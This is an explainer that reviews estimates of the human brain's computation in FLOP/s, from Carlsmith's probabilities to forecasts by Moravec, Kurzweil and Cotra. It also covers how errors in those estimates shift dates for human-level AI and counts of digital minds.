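The problem with Ma and Guo's storage figure is that they count patterns by treating two spikes as different signals if their timing differs by as little as the Planck time, about 5 × 10^-44 seconds. By comparison, the owl's auditory neurons respond to differences of microseconds. The estimated storage comes to 25 kilobytes for each of 3 × 10^14 synapses, while measurements of dendritic spines suggest fewer than 5 bits per synapse.

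Ma and Guo support the result by calculating that this many operations would need at least 2.37 watts at the Landauer limit, close to the 3 watts they allow for the brain's computing and communication. They conclude that the brain is 79% efficient. But they calculate the 2.37 watts from the FLOP/s figure, so it depends on the same assumption about timing. Measured spikes and synaptic events use millions or billions of times the Landauer minimum, which makes an efficiency of 79% very hard to believe.

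### Carlsmith's verdict

Carlsmith judged in 2020 that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is necessary. Carlsmith thought the evidence for figures below 10^13 was stronger than the evidence for figures above 10^17, partly because it is easier to show that some amount is enough than to show that a smaller amount is not.

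The more detailed probabilities are for the narrower question mentioned earlier, the minimum FLOP/s for a model that includes every neuron and synapse.

| FLOP/s needed | Carlsmith's probability | What could put the answer there |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 10^13 | 15% | Neurons fire less than 0.1 times a second, or one operation covers several spikes |
| 10^13 to 10^15 | 30% | Simple models of neurons and synapses are enough |
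| 10^15 to 10^17 | 30% | Learning, dendrites or the shape of synaptic responses need more computation |
| 10^17 to 10^21 | 20% | Single neurons need large networks, or synapses need constant updates |
| More than 10^21 | 5% | Arithmetic is a very inefficient way to reproduce the brain's physics, or the experts are badly wrong |

The first two rows add up to 45%, so the median is slightly above 10^15. This is consistent with the broader conclusion that 10^15 is probably enough, because a machine that only needs to match human performance does not have to include every neuron and synapse.

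These probabilities are Carlsmith's own judgement, and he says they kept changing even late in the project. The experts he consulted were not a representative sample. Some were recommended by other experts or came through professional and social connections, and Carlsmith thought this selection plausibly favoured people sympathetic to low estimates. A broader group might have supported a higher range.

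The range is still more useful than most older figures, because Carlsmith explains what would have to be true for the answer to fall in each part of it. For example, a reliable measurement of the average firing rate would change the probability that the answer lies in the lowest part, but it would do much less to settle whether learning requires a hundred operations per synaptic event.

### Dating human-level AI by the price of hardware

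Moravec and Kurzweil used their estimates to forecast when AI would reach human level. They estimated the brain's speed, then extended the trend in computer prices to find the year when an affordable machine would match it. Both knew that such a machine would also need software. Moravec thought that "computer power is the pacing factor for AI" and expected programs to improve as researchers got faster machines. Kurzweil expected much of the software to come from studying the brain.

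In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would perform 10^13 operations per second before 2010, and that a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. Ten years later, he estimated the brain's capacity at 10^14 operations per second by scaling up from the retina, and expected cheap machines to reach it in the 2020s. Kurzweil predicted in *The Singularity Is Near* that $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second by about 2020, and that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test by convincing people in conversation that it was human.

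The prices in the next table come from two machines. Roadrunner, an American supercomputer, reached 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008 and cost about $100 million. Carlsmith put the 2020 price of a V100, which performs 10^14 FLOP/s, at about $10,000.

| Forecast | Speed | Price | Expected date | What the money bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec (1988) | 10^13 | $10 million | Before 2010 | About 10^14 in 2008 |
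| Moravec (1988) | 10^13 | $1,000 | 2030 | About 10^13 in 2020 |
| Kurzweil (2005) | 10^16 | $1,000 | About 2020 | About 10^13 in 2020 |

Moravec's first two hardware forecasts came true early. His forecast for the 2020s has also held up fairly well, since the RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card released in 2022, has a peak speed of 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Kurzweil's hardware forecast for 2020 was too optimistic by a factor of about 1,000. The comparison is rough, because the V100 reaches 10^14 FLOP/s only with low-precision numbers, while Roadrunner's figure is for 64-bit numbers.

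But hardware that matched these estimates did not bring human-level AI. At the V100's price, 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range, would have cost about $10 million in 2020, not counting memory and connections between the chips. Large companies could easily have afforded that, but they had no program that could do everything a person does. Either matching the brain takes more computation than that, or researchers did not yet know how to make the right software. AI has improved rapidly since then, and much of the improvement came from better training, which suggests that software was at least a large part of the problem.

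Kurzweil's date of 2029 for human-level AI could still be about right, although models in late 2026 failed at more than half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Human-level AI by 2029 would be weak evidence for the estimate of 10^16, because today's best models run in data centres and depend on training that a comparison of hardware speeds leaves out.

### Dates for brain emulation

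Sandberg and Bostrom applied the same method to brain emulation in their 2008 report for the Future of Humanity Institute. They gave two dates for each level of detail, one from the price trend for ordinary computers and one from the trend for supercomputers. For a network of spiking neurons, they projected that $1 million would buy the required 10^18 FLOP/s in 2042 by the first trend and in 2019 by the second.

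The supercomputer dates do not match the stated price. The table gives 2008 as the year when $1 million would buy 10^15 FLOP/s, but that was Roadrunner's speed, and Roadrunner cost a hundred times as much. The report's own price formula gives 1.03 × 10^13 FLOP/s for $1 million in 2008, growing tenfold every 3.7 years. The wait for 10^18 is therefore:

3.7 × log10(10^18 / (1.03 × 10^13)) ≈ 18.5 years

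This puts the date in 2026 instead of 2019. The corrected forecast may be roughly right for 4-bit arithmetic, but it is too optimistic for 16-bit arithmetic and far too optimistic for the 64-bit arithmetic that supercomputer rankings measure. Reaching 10^18 FLOP/s takes 29 Rubin chips at 4 bits, which $1 million would buy if each cost about $35,000, or 250 chips at 16 bits, which it would buy if each cost about $4,000. AI chips of this class have usually sold for tens of thousands of dollars.

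The slower trend was more accurate. For a budget of $1 billion, Sandberg and Bostrom subtracted 19.1 years from its dates, which moves 10^18 FLOP/s from 2042 to about 2023. Frontier, an American supercomputer that cost roughly $600 million, passed that speed on the TOP500 benchmark in 2022. As with Moravec, the hardware forecast was fairly accurate, but it was meant to date the emulation of a human brain, which nobody has achieved.

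### From running a brain to training a model

Ajeya Cotra, the Open Philanthropy colleague who needed Carlsmith's estimates in FLOP/s, wrote the draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020). It uses the brain as a reference point to forecast when people could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. As Carlsmith notes, training turns computation and data into software that nobody knows how to write by hand, so a forecast of training costs includes some of the difficulty of creating the software, which Moravec and Kurzweil had to treat separately.

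One of Cotra's comparisons is with the computation a brain performs while a person grows up and learns. At 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, it comes to:

10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP

Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s gives a total of 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP over 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years. LineShine could perform 10^24 operations in a little over five days at its benchmark speed, and one Rubin chip would need about eight years to perform the same number at its 16-bit peak.

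AI developers passed the middle of this range several years ago. Google's language model PaLM, from 2022, has 540 billion parameters and trained on 780 billion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token:

6 × 5.4 × 10^11 × 7.8 × 10^11 ≈ 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP

PaLM fell far short of an adult at most work, so 10^24 FLOP was not enough with the methods of 2022. One reason is that a person learns from far less language. PaLM's training text amounts to 780 tokens for every second of those 32 years, while people talk at fewer than ten tokens per second.

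More recent models are closer to the top of the range and may still be inside it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their training compute had usually been too high. A model under that limit could have used 10^25 operations or nearly ten times that. Either way, models with very strong abilities were trained with no more computation than the brain performs in a lifetime at 10^17 FLOP/s.

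A lifetime's computation may not be enough for human-level AI, because a newborn's brain already has a structure that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, and the calculation leaves out the computation that produced it. Cotra therefore gave the lifetime comparison little weight. Another of her comparisons includes the computation in the nervous systems of our evolutionary ancestors and comes to about 10^41 FLOP. An engineer who understood learning well might need far less than this, because evolution was not directed at producing intelligence.

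Most of Cotra's forecast came from estimates between these extremes. For these, Cotra used the brain's FLOP/s as a guide to the size of the model, then estimated how much training data a model of that size would need. This can magnify an error in the brain estimate. If a model ten times larger also needs ten times as much data, training it takes a hundred times as much computation. Under that assumption, the four orders of magnitude between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s become eight orders of magnitude in the computation needed for training.

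In 2022, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. Her forecast also depends on spending, hardware prices and progress in algorithms, so it could change without a new estimate of the brain's computational capacity.

### How much the brain estimate changes the date

Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that exact figures were unnecessary, because needing ten times as much computation would delay an emulation by only about five years. At that rate, the four orders of magnitude in Carlsmith's main range are worth 20 years. The delay depends on how quickly the available computation grows:

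years = log10(error in the estimate) / log10(growth per year)

The table gives the delay for a 10,000-fold error. The first two rates come from the price trends in the Future of Humanity Institute report. The others concern training. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. In *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year* (2024), Sevilla and Roldán measured the growth in computation used for the largest training runs. Multiplying six by four, the low end of their range, gives the annual growth in "effective compute", which counts a sixfold gain in algorithmic efficiency as equal to a sixfold increase in hardware.

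| What grows | Growth per year | Years for a factor of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed per dollar, ordinary computers | 1.4 times | 26 |
| Speed per dollar, supercomputers | 1.9 times | 15 |
| Efficiency of algorithms alone | 6 times | 5 |
| Effective compute for training | 24 times | 3 |

If growth is as fast as the most aggressive forecasters expect, an error of a factor of 10,000 in the estimate of the brain's computational capacity therefore shifts the forecast by only three years. For someone with a fixed budget who waits for cheaper hardware, the same error shifts it by a generation. If training costs rise with the square of the model's speed, as in the simple assumption above, both shifts double for training.

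The fastest rate is unlikely to last long, because it comes partly from companies spending more on each training run. If computation grows fourfold a year while hardware gets only 1.4 times cheaper, spending has to grow nearly threefold a year. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years, so the sixfold rate may be a better guide for some developers. But more efficient algorithms do not necessarily bring today's models closer to learning as a person does.

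### Recent forecasts and the number of digital minds

Some of the best-known recent forecasts no longer start with estimates of the brain's computation. The scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025), for example, relied largely on the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete and how quickly that length is growing. This approach avoids the uncertainty about synapses and firing rates, but it is unclear how well performance on software tasks predicts performance on other tasks. When models could do little of what people do, the brain was one of the few guides to how much computation they might need, but forecasters can now measure the models' abilities directly.

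Brain estimates are still often used to try to calculate how many minds the world's computers could support. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, divides the computation available for AI by 10^16 FLOP/s, the middle of a range from 10^15 to 10^17, to count "brain-equivalents". Data centres used an average of 4.7 × 10^10 watts in 2024. Sharma divides this by 1.3 to allow for cooling and other overheads, then assumes that 5% to 30% of the rest goes to AI and that each joule supports 10^12 FLOP. The result is 1.8 × 10^21 to 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP/s, or about 180,000 to 1.1 million brain-equivalents.

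An error in the brain estimate affects the number of brain-equivalents much more than it affects a forecast date. Using Carlsmith's range instead of 10^16 FLOP/s gives between 18,000 and 1.1 billion brain-equivalents. Sharma calls the unit a rough yardstick and does not claim that 10^16 FLOP/s would amount to a human mind.

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, by Derek Shiller of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, forecasts how many AI systems will have traits that might make people consider them worthy of moral concern, such as stable goals, a consistent personality and general intelligence. One forecast is based on how many such systems people are likely to use, and another on how many the world's chips could run. Together they suggest hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. Only the forecast from chips requires an estimate of the computation each mind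 needs, for which Shiller uses Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s. He expects demand to limit the numbers more than computing power does, but if each mind needed 10^17 FLOP/s, the same chips could run only a hundredth as many, and computing power might become the tighter limit.

Even a correct estimate of the brain's computational capacity would not determine how many individuals a computer contains. Shiller describes a single model, running on one group of chips, that produces the conversation of a hundred virtual friends. He counts each friend as a separate individual, but dividing the chips' speed by the brain's could give a much larger or smaller number.
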